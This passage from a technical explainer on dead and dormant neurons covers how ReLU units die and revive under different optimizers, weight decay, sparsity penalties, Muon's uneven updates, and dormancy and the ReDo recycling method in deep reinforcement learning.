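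They then trained ten-layer networks with two neurons per layer to learn |x|, 1,000 times for each of two initializations. With the standard symmetric scheme, 93.6% of networks collapsed to a constant and 2.2% learned the function. Their own scheme, which gives each neuron one randomly chosen weight or bias that can't be negative, cut the collapses to 40.3% and raised the successes to 37.3%. However, it didn't prevent networks from dying later, as 18.3% were alive at the start and collapsed during training, compared with 5.6% under the symmetric scheme. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that another asymmetric scheme greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

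In *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, Rister and Rubin (2020) pointed out that the earlier derivations relied on some non-trivial assumptions. They proved the result about depth without those assumptions, and showed that a network can grow indefinitely deep and stay alive if it also grows wider. The final version of Lu and colleagues' paper contains the same bound on survival.

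Individual neurons in a language model can die, but death of the whole network is not a practical concern. The feed-forward layers have thousands of neurons, which makes (1/2)^N negligible, and skip connections carry information past any layer that outputs nothing.

### Revival through changed inputs

A neuron's pre-activation depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so changes in earlier layers can revive a dead neuron. Suppose the example neuron's first input comes from an earlier ReLU neuron, whose output grows to 3.5 on some training example while the second input is zero. The pre-activation becomes 0.6 × 3.5 − 2 = 0.1, which is positive, so the neuron receives a gradient again.

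A dead neuron in the first hidden layer of a simple network stays dead, because its inputs are the data, which training doesn't change. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) states this as a lemma, "Dead neurons keep dead", for a network trained on two data points. In deeper layers, Shin and Karniadakis call a neuron tentatively dead if some change in its inputs could activate it, and permanently dead if none could. If the example neuron's weights were −0.6 and −0.4, it would be permanently dead behind a ReLU layer, since inputs from such a layer are never negative. Shin and Karniadakis also show that if every neuron in a layer is dead, none of the network's dead neurons can revive.

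Dead neurons have more ways to revive in transformers, because even the first feed-forward layer gets its inputs from trainable components, and those inputs can be negative. However, layer normalisation limits this by bounding the length of the input vector. If that length can't exceed R, the pre-activation can't exceed ‖w‖R + b. A neuron with a bias below −‖w‖R therefore stays dead whatever the direction of its input vector, unless the normalisation's scaling weights grow.

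A dead neuron revives only by accident. The gradient that passes back through a neuron to earlier layers also contains the factor h′(zᵢ), so none passes through a dead one. Earlier layers are updated using gradients from the live neurons, and these updates may or may not change the dead neuron's inputs enough to reactivate it.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how often dead neurons revive in ResNet-18. With Adam, over 99% of the neurons that died never revived. With SGD and momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived neurons soon died again. These runs included a penalty that makes neurons more likely to die, so revival may be more common in ordinary training.

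*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) appears to use a looser definition of "dead" when it says that ReLU neurons rarely stay dead throughout training. Its example is a neuron that is silent on the current training example and fires on the next. The stricter definition doesn't count that neuron as dead, because it requires a neuron to be silent on the whole dataset.

A penalty on the weights can move a dead neuron, because the penalty's gradient doesn't pass through the activation function. Weight decay does this too, but it only shrinks the weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) studies a penalty that pushes the incoming weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with one another. As the live neurons learn, this penalty rotates the dead ones, which can make some of them fire again but isn't guaranteed to.

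### Revival through momentum

Adam, and SGD with momentum, base each step on a running average of past gradients, so a neuron's weights keep moving for a while after its gradient falls to zero. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, Adam's update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − η · m / (√v + ε)

where g is the current gradient and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Under a steady gradient, each step has size η. Once the gradient stops, m shrinks by 10% per step while √v barely changes, so the remaining steps are about 0.90η, 0.81η, 0.73η and so on. They add up to about nine full steps.

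With a learning rate of 0.001, momentum therefore moves each weight by about another 0.009. The example neuron has two weights and a bias, so its pre-activation could rise by at most about 0.027, but it would have to rise by 1.4 for the neuron to become active. Momentum can revive a neuron only if its pre-activation is just below zero on some example and rising. More often, momentum lowers the pre-activation further, because the last gradients before the neuron died were usually the ones that pushed it down.

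Momentum can also kill neurons that fire rarely. If a neuron has had almost no gradient for a long time and then fires once, Adam divides by a very small √v. That single gradient can move each weight by about 32η in total, with no further examples to correct the movement. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) calls this out-of-date momentum "stale momentum" and identifies it as a cause of neuron death.

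### Revival with smooth activation functions

GELU and SiLU have a nonzero slope on the negative side, so their neurons almost always receive some gradient. The amount depends heavily on the function and on how negative the pre-activation is.

| Pre-activation | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.091 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000007 | −0.027 |
| −10 | 0 | −8 × 10⁻²² | −0.0004 |

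The example neuron would not be stuck if it used GELU, because the slope at −1.4 is about −0.13. But at −5, the gradient for a GELU neuron's incoming weights is about 140,000 times smaller than it would be with a slope of 1, compared with about 38 times smaller for SiLU. Under plain SGD, the GELU neuron is effectively dead, while the SiLU neuron still learns slowly. Adam offsets much of this difference by dividing by the size of recent gradients, until those gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator.

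This might help explain why Singh and Sajjad found far more dead neurons in Phi-2, which uses GELU, than in the SiLU models, but the gap could also come from their threshold or from other differences between the models.

The slopes in the table are negative, which creates another difficulty. GELU reaches its minimum at a pre-activation of about −0.75 and SiLU at about −1.28. To the left of these points, both functions rise towards zero. Suppose a SiLU neuron at −5 has a positive outgoing weight, and the network's output is too low. A large positive activation would help most, but because the local slope is negative, the gradient step makes the pre-activation more negative, which only brings the activation closer to zero. If the network's output is too high, the step moves the pre-activation towards the minimum, but getting past it takes a different gradient or a large step.

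Leaky ReLU avoids this problem by having a small positive slope below zero, so its gradient points the right way. But Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that neurons with near-zero output also accumulated in networks that used Leaky ReLU or Swish.

A neuron in a SwiGLU layer multiplies its gate, SiLU(g), by u, where g and u are weighted sums of the layer's input. The gradient for the weights in g contains u times the SiLU's slope at g, and the gradient for the weights in u contains SiLU(g). At g = −5, these factors are about −0.027u and −0.033, so a nearly closed gate slows learning without stopping it.

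### Why gradient descent does not search for a better setting

Suppose the example network would make far fewer errors if the dead neuron's bias were −0.2 instead of −2. With its current weights, the neuron is silent for every bias below −0.6, so the loss is flat over that range. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current bias and doesn't evaluate the loss at −0.2. That slope is zero, so the update to the bias is zero at any learning rate.

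The same flatness explains why gradient descent doesn't remove the neuron. Setting all its weights to zero would leave every output unchanged, so doing this wouldn't lower the loss. The loss also doesn't include the memory and computation the neuron uses.

Training can still succeed because other neurons continue to learn. Jiang (2019) argues in *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* that gradient descent reaches zero training loss as long as a certain matrix keeps full rank. Each row of the matrix describes how one weight affects the network's function. A dead neuron's rows are all zero, but the matrix for a large network has many more rows than it needs, so it can still have full rank when some of them are zero.

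Random changes to the weights can revive a dead neuron, but slowly. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues added random noise to every neuron in their digit classifier, far fewer dead neurons accumulated than when they added it only to live ones, because the noise revived some of the dead. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of at most about 0.007 per weight at each step. With noise of that size, the example neuron's pre-activation would take about 20,000 steps to drift by a typical distance of 1.4, and it would be as likely to drift down as up.

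## How do weight decay, sparsity penalties and the optimizer change this?

A dead neuron gets no gradient from the loss, but weight decay still shrinks its weights at every step, usually without reviving it. Penalties on weights or activations can also silence neurons that were firing. The optimizer determines how far a neuron's weights move when their gradient is small.

### What weight decay does to a dead neuron

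In its most common form, weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The factor is the same for dead and living neurons. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a dead neuron's weights lose 0.003% of their size per step. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of each weight remains.

If the weights and bias decay together, both are multiplied by the same positive fraction c. The pre-activation on any fixed input becomes c(w·x + b), which has the same sign as before, so the neuron stays dead. The example neuron from the previous section has inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.6 and −0.4, and a bias of −2. Its highest pre-activation rises from −1.4 to about −0.07 after 100,000 steps, but never reaches zero.

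Decay does make accidental revival easier. With random noise of the size discussed in the previous section, the pre-activation would need about 20,000 steps to drift by 1.4, but only about 50 to drift by 0.07. However, the neuron's outgoing weight has also shrunk to 5% of its old size, so if the neuron fired again, it would contribute about 0.25% of what it could have before.

Many training recipes exempt biases from decay, which allows some dead neurons to revive. Suppose a neuron has two inputs between 1 and 2, two incoming weights of −3 and a bias of 0.5. Its highest pre-activation is −3 − 3 + 0.5 = −5.5. Decay shrinks the weights but leaves the bias at 0.5, so the neuron starts to fire once both weights rise above −0.25, a twelfth of their original size. At the decay rate above, this takes about 83,000 steps.

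Weight decay can't revive a dead neuron with a negative bias by shrinking its weights, because that only moves its pre-activation closer to the bias. The language models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* have no biases in their feed-forward layers, so decay rescales their pre-activations without changing any signs.

### How often a neuron must fire to withstand decay

A neuron that fires rarely gets a gradient only when it fires, but decay shrinks its weights all the time. Plain SGD with an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight, gives the simplest version of this contest. The update is

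w ← w − η(g + λw)

where g is the gradient of the original loss. Suppose the neuron fires on a fraction p of examples, and on those examples a gradient of average size g pushes the weight away from zero. The weight keeps its size when

p · g = λ · w

The learning rate scales both the gradient step and the weight decay, so it doesn't affect the break-even firing rate, at which the two balance. With a gradient of 1, a weight of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, that rate is one example in 100,000. Batch size makes no difference on average, because a larger batch is more likely to include an example that activates the neuron but averages that example's gradient over more examples.

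If g were fixed, a neuron that fired half as often would simply settle at half the weight. But the gradient for a neuron's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, and vice versa. Consider a ReLU neuron with one input x, no bias, incoming weight w and outgoing weight a. When it fires, let k = |δ|x, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The average changes per step are

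change in w = η(pka − λw)

change in a = η(pkw − λa)

When the two weights are equal, each changes by a fraction η(pk − λ) of its value per step. Both grow if p is above λ/k and shrink towards zero if it is below, since the gradient that supports each weight weakens as the other shrinks. With both weights at 0.1 and a gradient of 1, k is 10, so the threshold λ/k is again one example in 100,000.

An L2 penalty can therefore eliminate a useful neuron just because it is rarely needed. As the neuron fades, the network's errors on the few examples that activate it may increase, which strengthens the gradient and may save the neuron. This effect is limited in language models, because the derivative of the usual loss with respect to any one output score never exceeds 1 in size. A surname detector that fires 1.5 times per 10 million tokens would need to fire nearly 70 times as often to reach the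 break-even rate in the example.

### Why Adam and AdamW differ

If an L2 penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides it by √v, the typical size of the weight's recent gradients. For a dead neuron, the penalty is the whole gradient, λw. Once older gradients have faded from v, √v is about λ|w|, so each step is about the full learning rate, whatever λ is. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 loses most of its size within a few hundred steps.

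AdamW, the standard variant for language models, applies the decay separately and doesn't divide it by √v. With the same learning rate and a decay of 0.1, the weight shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 7,000 steps to halve.

Unlike proportional decay, Adam with L2 can change the sign of a pre-activation, because it moves weights towards zero by nearly equal amounts. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 3 and ten weights of −0.4, with no bias and all inputs equal to 1. Its pre-activation is 3 − 4 = −1. If every weight moves 0.2 towards zero, the pre-activation becomes 2.8 − 2 = 0.8 and the neuron fires.

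AdamW is also much kinder to neurons that fire rarely. The total movement of about 32η that follows a single gradient after a long silence can now work in the neuron's favour. Decay removes ηλw per step, so the break-even condition is

32p = λw

where p is now the fraction of training steps on which the neuron fires at least once. With a decay of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1, this is about one step in 3,200. If each step covers a million tokens, the neuron needs to fire only once in more than three billion tokens.

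The result depends on Adam's settings. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* uses a shorter memory for v (β₂ = 0.95 instead of 0.999). An isolated gradient then moves a weight by only about 5.8η, so the neuron would have to fire on about one step in 600. These estimates assume that every gradient pushes the weight in the same direction, but real gradients partly cancel, so real neurons would need to fire more often. Even so, the low firing rate required may help explain how language models trained with weight decay can keep detectors for uncommon words.

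### Dead filters in image classifiers

*On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) found that these penalties could make most of the filters in a small image classifier inactive. A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in an image, and is comparable to a neuron. The paper counted a filter as inactive if its activation never exceeded 10⁻¹² on the training set, which is nearly the same as the strict definition of dead.

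Their main network had seven convolutional layers with 1,856 filters and used ReLU and batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Optimizer and penalty | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
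| Adam, no penalty | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

Hardly any filters were inactive without a penalty, so the penalty is very likely the cause. Adam with L2 silenced far more filters than Adam with weight decay at similar test error. This fits the calculation above. Mehta and colleagues also checked directly that parameters with small gradients shrink faster under Adam with L2 than under weight decay or SGD with L2. Their weight decay factor doesn't include the learning rate, so at their learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.0001 is equivalent to 0.1 in the formula at the start of this section.

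Adam silenced more filters than SGD even with weight decay, so the way it handles L2 can't fully explain the difference. Mehta and colleagues propose that Adam learns more selective filters, which fire on fewer inputs. In the sixth layer of the CIFAR-100 network, Adam learned negative biases, so every filter fired on at most half of its inputs, while SGD left some biases positive. A selective filter gets a gradient from the loss less often, but the penalty acts on it at every step. With Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.0001, 67% of the filters in that layer became inactive. It remained unclear why Adam learns more selective filters.

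Harder tasks left fewer filters inactive. When the network classified computer-drawn objects from 30 categories, 70% of filters were inactive with a plain background and 57% with a cluttered one. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, the effect disappeared. One would expect this if being needed often keeps a filter active.

Many of the silenced filters were unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, removing the filters that Adam and the L2 penalty had almost switched off eliminated 74% of the convolutional weights and left the error at 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, the Adam network with 71% of its filters inactive matched the best SGD network, which had no inactive filters. But a stronger penalty can silence so many filters that the error rises. Raising Adam's L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.001 on CIFAR-10 increased the share of inactive filters from 71% to 85% and the error from 10.5%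 to 13.1%.

These are small networks from 2018, and the L2 results with Adam don't apply directly to language models trained with AdamW. But the results show that training can switch off a large part of a network when the loss penalizes large weights.

### Penalties on activations

An L1 penalty on activations adds the average absolute activation, multiplied by a coefficient, to the loss. When a neuron fires, the penalty pushes its activation towards zero with a constant strength, c. The activation shrinks if increasing it by one unit would reduce the original loss by less than c. The penalty can therefore silence a neuron, but it can't revive one, because a silent ReLU neuron gets no gradient from the penalty either.

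Firing rarely hurts a neuron less under this penalty than under weight decay. A neuron provides its benefit and incurs the penalty only when it fires, so its firing rate cancels out when the two are compared. A neuron that helps a lot on a few inputs can therefore outlast one that helps only slightly on many. However, models are often trained with weight decay as well, which still works against neurons that fire rarely.

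Researchers from Sakana AI and NVIDIA used an L1 penalty in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* to make language models run faster, since a computer can skip neurons whose activation is zero. They trained their main test model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, 5,632 neurons per feed-forward layer and a gated version of ReLU, on 30 billion tokens. An average token activated 911 neurons per layer without the penalty and 29 with the recommended coefficient of 0.00002.

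The penalised model did almost as well as the unpenalised one, with an average accuracy of 46.2% on seven tasks, compared with 46.4%, and a cross-entropy loss (a measure of next-token prediction error) of 2.297, compared with 2.255. But the share of neurons that stayed silent for a whole million-token step passed 30% after roughly a thousand steps, and it was higher with stronger penalties. The researchers describe these neurons as permanently inactive, though their count covers only one step at a time.

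The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. One was to train for 5,000 steps without the penalty and then increase it gradually over another 5,000. Almost no neurons died, even though the final coefficient was 15 times the recommended one. This suggests that neurons are most likely to die early in training, before they have learned anything useful enough to outweigh the penalty. However, the number of active neurons per token rose slowly during training and ended at 108.

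The other remedy was to partially reset dead neurons after every step. For each neuron whose gate was always negative, it replaced the incoming gate weights with 90% of their current value plus 10% of a fresh random draw. Repeating this makes the neuron's weight vector point in a new random direction. If the old weights were about as large as at initialization, the accumulated noise is larger than what remains of them after roughly 15 steps.

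This also eliminated nearly all the dead neurons, but the model's loss hardly changed (2.298, up from 2.297). Each token still activated 29 neurons per layer on average. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, a gain small enough to be chance. So reviving almost a third of the neurons made little or no difference to how well the model predicted text. Perhaps the model already had enough neurons for 30 billion tokens of training, or perhaps the revived neurons fired without learning much. Longer training runs might help show which explanation is right.

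Sparse autoencoders can lose features, called latents, in the same way, because they often use an L1 penalty to keep only a few latents active at once. A ReLU latent that stops firing gets no gradient from the penalty or from the error in reconstructing the activations. Reviving it takes something beyond ordinary gradient descent on that loss, such as resetting its weights to new random values or adding a loss term that includes the silent latents.

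### How Muon leaves some neurons with small updates

With Muon, a neuron can stop learning even though its gradient isn't zero. A layer's incoming weights form a matrix with one row for each of its m neurons and one column for each of its n inputs. Feed-forward layers usually have more neurons than inputs, so the matrix is tall. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, M, and uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ to split it into n independent directions, whose different strengths are in Σ. It then drops Σ and steps along UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

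This doesn't give every neuron the same step. Consider a layer with three neurons and two inputs:

| Neuron | Averaged gradient | Muon's step, before the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.995) |
| C | (0, 0.01) | (0, 0.0995) |

Neuron B's gradient is a tenth the size of A's, but B gets almost the same step because it accounts for most of the gradient in the second direction. Neuron C shares that direction, and its gradient is a tenth the size of B's, so its step is also a tenth the size of B's. Under Adam, by contrast, a steady gradient of 0.01 would produce as large a step as a steady gradient of 1.

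Dewulf and colleagues prove a general limit on these steps. A neuron's leverage ℓᵢ is the squared length of its row in UVᵀ. If σₙ is the smallest strength in Σ, then

ℓᵢ ≤ ‖Mᵢ‖² / σₙ²

where Mᵢ is the neuron's row of M. The proof is short. Mᵢ has the same length as UᵢΣ, and multiplying by Σ stretches every vector by at least σₙ. Dividing by σₙ therefore gives an upper limit on the length of Uᵢ, which is also the length of the neuron's step. In the example, σₙ is about 0.1005, so neuron C's leverage can't exceed (0.01/0.1005)² ≈ 0.0099, which is exactly what it gets. When σₙ is very close to zero, the limit is too high to be informative.

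The leverages in a tall matrix add up to n, so the average is n/m, or a quarter in a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs. If some neurons have more, others must have less. In a square or wide matrix, every row of the step has length 1 when M has full rank, so no neuron gets a smaller update than the others. This would explain why the audit of openly available models found dead neurons in Laguna-XS.2's ordinary feed-forward layer but none in its experts, which have wide matrices.

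The bound shows that small gradients lead to small steps, but a neuron stays dead only if small steps also keep its gradients small. The gradient formulas suggest how this could happen. If a neuron's incoming weights hardly move, it may never respond strongly to anything useful. Its weak activation then makes the gradients for its outgoing weights small, and small outgoing weights reduce the gradients for its incoming weights.

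In the models that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon, neurons split into two groups, one with leverage near the average and the other with leverage near zero. After an unstable period at the start, the distribution of leverage barely changed. With a squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU, the neurons with the lowest leverage also collapsed early and never recovered. These neurons are dead in the sense that they barely learn, but they may still fire.

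### Do equal updates improve the model?

The direct remedy is to rescale the rows of Muon's step to equal length. An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, does this approximately, using a running average of each row's size. Dewulf and colleagues designed U-NorMuon, which uses only the current step and rescales only tall matrices. U-NorMuon removed the group of dead neurons in all their experiments.

Rescaling can make the directions unequal, although Muon is meant to treat them equally. In the three-neuron example, making the rows equal would give neurons B and C the same step, so the second direction would get twice as much total squared movement as the first. Aurora, the optimizer that Dewulf and colleagues propose, alternates between equalising the rows and equalising the directions until both are nearly equal.

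They compared the optimizers on models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. At the smaller size, the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) was 2.591 with Muon, 2.577 with NorMuon and 2.561 with U-NorMuon. They report that Aurora had a lower loss than Muon and NorMuon at both sizes. They also tested the models on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The last column below excludes one of these, MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

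| Optimizer | 340M, average of 8 | 1.1B, average of 8 | 1.1B, MMLU only | 1.1B, average without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 59.7 |
| NorMuon | 45.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 | 58.7 |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 59.3 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 | 59.8 |

Aurora's lead over Muon at 1.1 billion parameters comes almost entirely from MMLU. On the other seven benchmarks, its average lead is only 0.1 points. U-NorMuon also prevents neuron death, but its overall average is lower than Muon's. If preventing neuron death were the main source of Aurora's improvement, U-NorMuon should have improved on Muon too.

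The loss figures for the smaller model are also inconclusive. Muon normally uses a quick approximation to UVᵀ. When Dewulf and colleagues computed UVᵀ more accurately, without equalising the rows, the loss of a 340-million-parameter model fell from 2.607 to 2.577. This improvement of 0.030 is as large as the gap between Muon and U-NorMuon. The loss also depended on how the rows were rescaled. Across nine row-rescaling variants, it ranged from 2.561 to 2.577, a spread more than half as large as that gap.

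Some of the evidence favours equal updates. U-NorMuon, the variant with the lowest loss, rescaled only the incoming weight matrices, the ones where leverage can be unequal. Aurora's advantage over Muon also grew steadily with the width of the feed-forward layers, and wider layers have lower average leverage and more room for neurons to fall behind. But equalising the rows also gives larger steps to living neurons with below-average updates, so the benefit could come from them rather than the revived ones.

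It also matters that Dewulf and colleagues are presenting their own optimizer. Their benchmark results differ from those in their original blog post. They attribute the difference to better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), so the ranking may be sensitive to tuning. They make a good case that Muon can leave neurons with almost no updates and that equalising the rows prevents this, but a much weaker case that this is why their models improved. A more direct test of that explanation would boost only the updates of dead neurons and leave the rest of Muon's step unchanged.

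## Why do dormant neurons accumulate in deep reinforcement learning?

In deep reinforcement learning, the share of dormant neurons tends to grow during training. The best-supported explanation is that the network's targets keep changing, partly because the network helps to set them. Most of the evidence comes from Sokar and colleagues, who studied agents playing Atari games and produced the same growth in an image classifier by repeatedly changing its labels.

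### How a value network helps to set its own targets

Many game-playing agents use a value network, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given state of the game. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. The target for the network's estimate Q(s, a) is then

r + γ · max Q̄(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of the value network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals.

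Suppose the reward is 1 and the target network's best estimate for the new state is 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the next refresh raises that estimate to 15, the target for the same experience becomes 15.85. In image classification, a photograph of a cat normally keeps the same label throughout training.

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN, an influential Atari agent from 2015, has a default ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps. With batches of 32, it trains on each stored step about 8 times on average. At a ratio of 2, that rises to about 64 times.

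### The growth of dormancy in DQN, DrQ and SAC

Sokar and colleagues first counted neurons with a dormancy score of zero, meaning they output zero on every sampled input. In DQN, the percentage of these neurons rose steadily during training. It also rose in DrQ(ε), an agent designed to learn Atari games from little experience, and in SAC, which they used to control simulated robots. In SAC, it rose in both the network that chooses actions (the actor) and the network that estimates their value (the critic).

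Another of their measurements limits how many neurons can have been dead in the last hidden layer of a DQN trained on the game Demon Attack. They calculated the layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in its activations, and found that it averaged 449. A dead neuron adds nothing to the rank, and the layer has 512 neurons, so on average at most 63 of them (about 12%) can have been dead on the inputs used. The earlier layers could have had a higher share of dead neurons.

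### Changing targets as a cause

To test whether changing targets cause dormancy, Sokar and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 passes through the data. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but it rose when they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes, with a sharp jump at each shuffle.

The timing of the jumps is good evidence that the changes themselves caused the increase. But shuffled labels may be harder to learn than real ones, so the two runs could also differ in difficulty. A run with labels shuffled once and then kept fixed would have separated the effect of changing the labels from the effect of harder labels.

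The researchers also tested offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and never collects new data. Dormancy still grew when the agent used ordinary moving targets. It fell when the targets were random but fixed, so random targets don't make neurons dormant if they stay the same.

The offline result also shows that dormancy can grow when the data does not change. Sokar and colleagues conclude that changing data is not a major factor. Their conclusion is reasonable, although changing data could still add to the problem in agents that collect their own experience.

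Changing targets could cause dormant neurons to accumulate because large updates can kill ReLU neurons. With fixed targets, errors usually shrink during training, so the updates shrink too and fewer neurons die. When the targets change, the errors and updates become large again. Dead ReLU neurons get no gradient and rarely recover, so each change could kill several neurons and revive very few.

If this were the whole explanation, Leaky ReLU should largely solve the problem, because its slope is never zero. Sokar and colleagues tried it with a negative-side slope of 0.01 and found only slightly fewer dormant neurons. However, they used a dormancy threshold of 0.1. A Leaky ReLU neuron whose input is always negative has very small outputs, so it can easily count as dormant while still receiving a gradient. The result shows that weak activity persists under Leaky ReLU, but it doesn't show that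 those neurons are stuck.

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyse changing data and changing targets mathematically. They treat training as a series of fitting problems, each starting from the solution to the previous one. At the start of each new problem, the gradient has one part that comes from the change in targets and another that comes from new data. The new-data part shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of episodes so far, because the newest episode makes up only 1/k of the stored data.

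This fits the finding that changing data matters less than changing targets, since only the data part has to shrink as the buffer grows. Wu and colleagues, however, use the formula to argue that the whole gradient fades, which leaves the agent less able to learn. They get this result by removing the target part, but removing it is exact only for the last step of an episode, where there is no later value to estimate. They also track gradients instead of dormant neurons, so their theory doesn't directly explain dormancy.

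### Why more updates make dormancy worse

Raising the replay ratio lets agents train more on the same experience, but it often makes them perform worse. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN with replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and found more dormant neurons and worse performance at higher ratios. They call this a correlation and say that dormancy could account for the drop in performance.

Each of these runs lasted 10 million frames, or 2.5 million agent steps. The default ratio gives 625,000 gradient updates in that time, and a ratio of 2 gives 5 million. The researchers also refreshed the target network more often at higher ratios, every 8,000 steps at the default and every 1,000 at a ratio of 2. So the agents with the most gradient updates also had the most target network refreshes, and either could have caused the extra dormant neurons.

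Cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its original value at a replay ratio of 1 reduced dormancy and improved performance, but the percentage of dormant neurons was still high.

When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of every layer, the percentage of dormant neurons stayed about the same. This is evidence against the idea that dormant neurons are simply the ones the task doesn't require. If the game required a fixed number of neurons and the rest went dormant, a network four times as wide should have had a much higher percentage of dormant neurons.

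### Dormant neurons usually stay dormant

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons in DQN's last hidden layer increasingly tended to stay dormant as training went on. They compared the neurons that were currently dormant with those that had been dormant earlier, using the overlap coefficient, which rose during training. This coefficient is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. For example, if 40 neurons were dormant earlier, 100 are dormant now and 38 are in both sets, the coefficient is 38/40, or 0.95.

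They also permanently removed neurons from DQN as soon as those neurons became dormant, and DQN performed just as well. So did SAC when they removed its dormant neurons every 200,000 steps.

Removing silent neurons should have little immediate effect, so the more informative finding is that the agents did no worse later on. Evidently these neurons weren't going to recover and become useful, much like the silent neurons that Wild and Anderson switched off in their transformer. But pruning can't test whether the agents would have done better if those neurons had been working.

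### Learning from an agent with many dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues next tested whether a network with many dormant neurons could still learn something new. They produced such a network by training DQN on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1. They then trained it to copy the outputs of another DQN agent that played well, and trained a freshly initialized network on the same task.

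The fresh network improved throughout, and its dormancy stayed stable. The old network got worse, and its number of dormant neurons kept rising even though the targets were now fixed. So changing targets aren't the only thing that can make dormancy grow. However, the switch to a new task was itself a large change of target, and its effects may have lingered.

It is also odd that the old network got steadily worse, because a network with too few working neurons would normally learn slowly or stop improving. The decline suggests that something else was wrong too, and 40 million frames of training could have changed much more than the number of dormant neurons. The experiment is good evidence that the old network was in a bad state to learn from, but weaker evidence that dormancy was the reason.

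### How ReDo recycles dormant neurons

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", repairs the network while training continues. In most of the DQN experiments it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, run 64 stored inputs through the network and calculate each neuron's dormancy score.
2. Select every neuron with a score of 0.1 or less.
3. Replace its incoming weights with new random ones, drawn from the same distribution as at initialization.
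4. Set its outgoing weights to zero and carry on training.

A dead neuron contributes nothing before the reset because its activation is zero, and it still contributes nothing just afterwards, even if its activation is now 2, because its outgoing weight is zero. Resetting a dormant neuron that was weakly active removes a small contribution. If its activation was 0.05 and its outgoing weight 0.4, the reset removes 0.02 from the next layer's input.

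The recycled neuron can learn because it fires. Suppose its activation is 2 on some example and the network's output is too low, with δ = −1. The gradient for the outgoing weight is then −2, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight from 0 to 0.2. From the next step, the incoming weights can change too. If the incoming weights and bias had also been set to zero, the ReLU neuron would have had no gradient for any of its weights and could not have learned.

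Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights and got worse results, which they attribute to the sudden change in the network's output. Rescaling the new incoming weights to match those of the active neurons made little difference.

ReDo's benefit depends on which neurons it resets. In one comparison, the researchers reset a predetermined percentage of neurons every 1,000 steps, starting at 10% and gradually falling to zero. Performance collapsed when they reset random neurons or the most active ones, but not when they reset the least active.

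ReDo also worked better with a threshold of 0.1 than with a threshold of zero. At 0.1, it resets weakly active neurons as well as silent ones, so part of its benefit may come from replacing neurons that still worked but contributed little.

### How ReDo compares with full resets and weight decay

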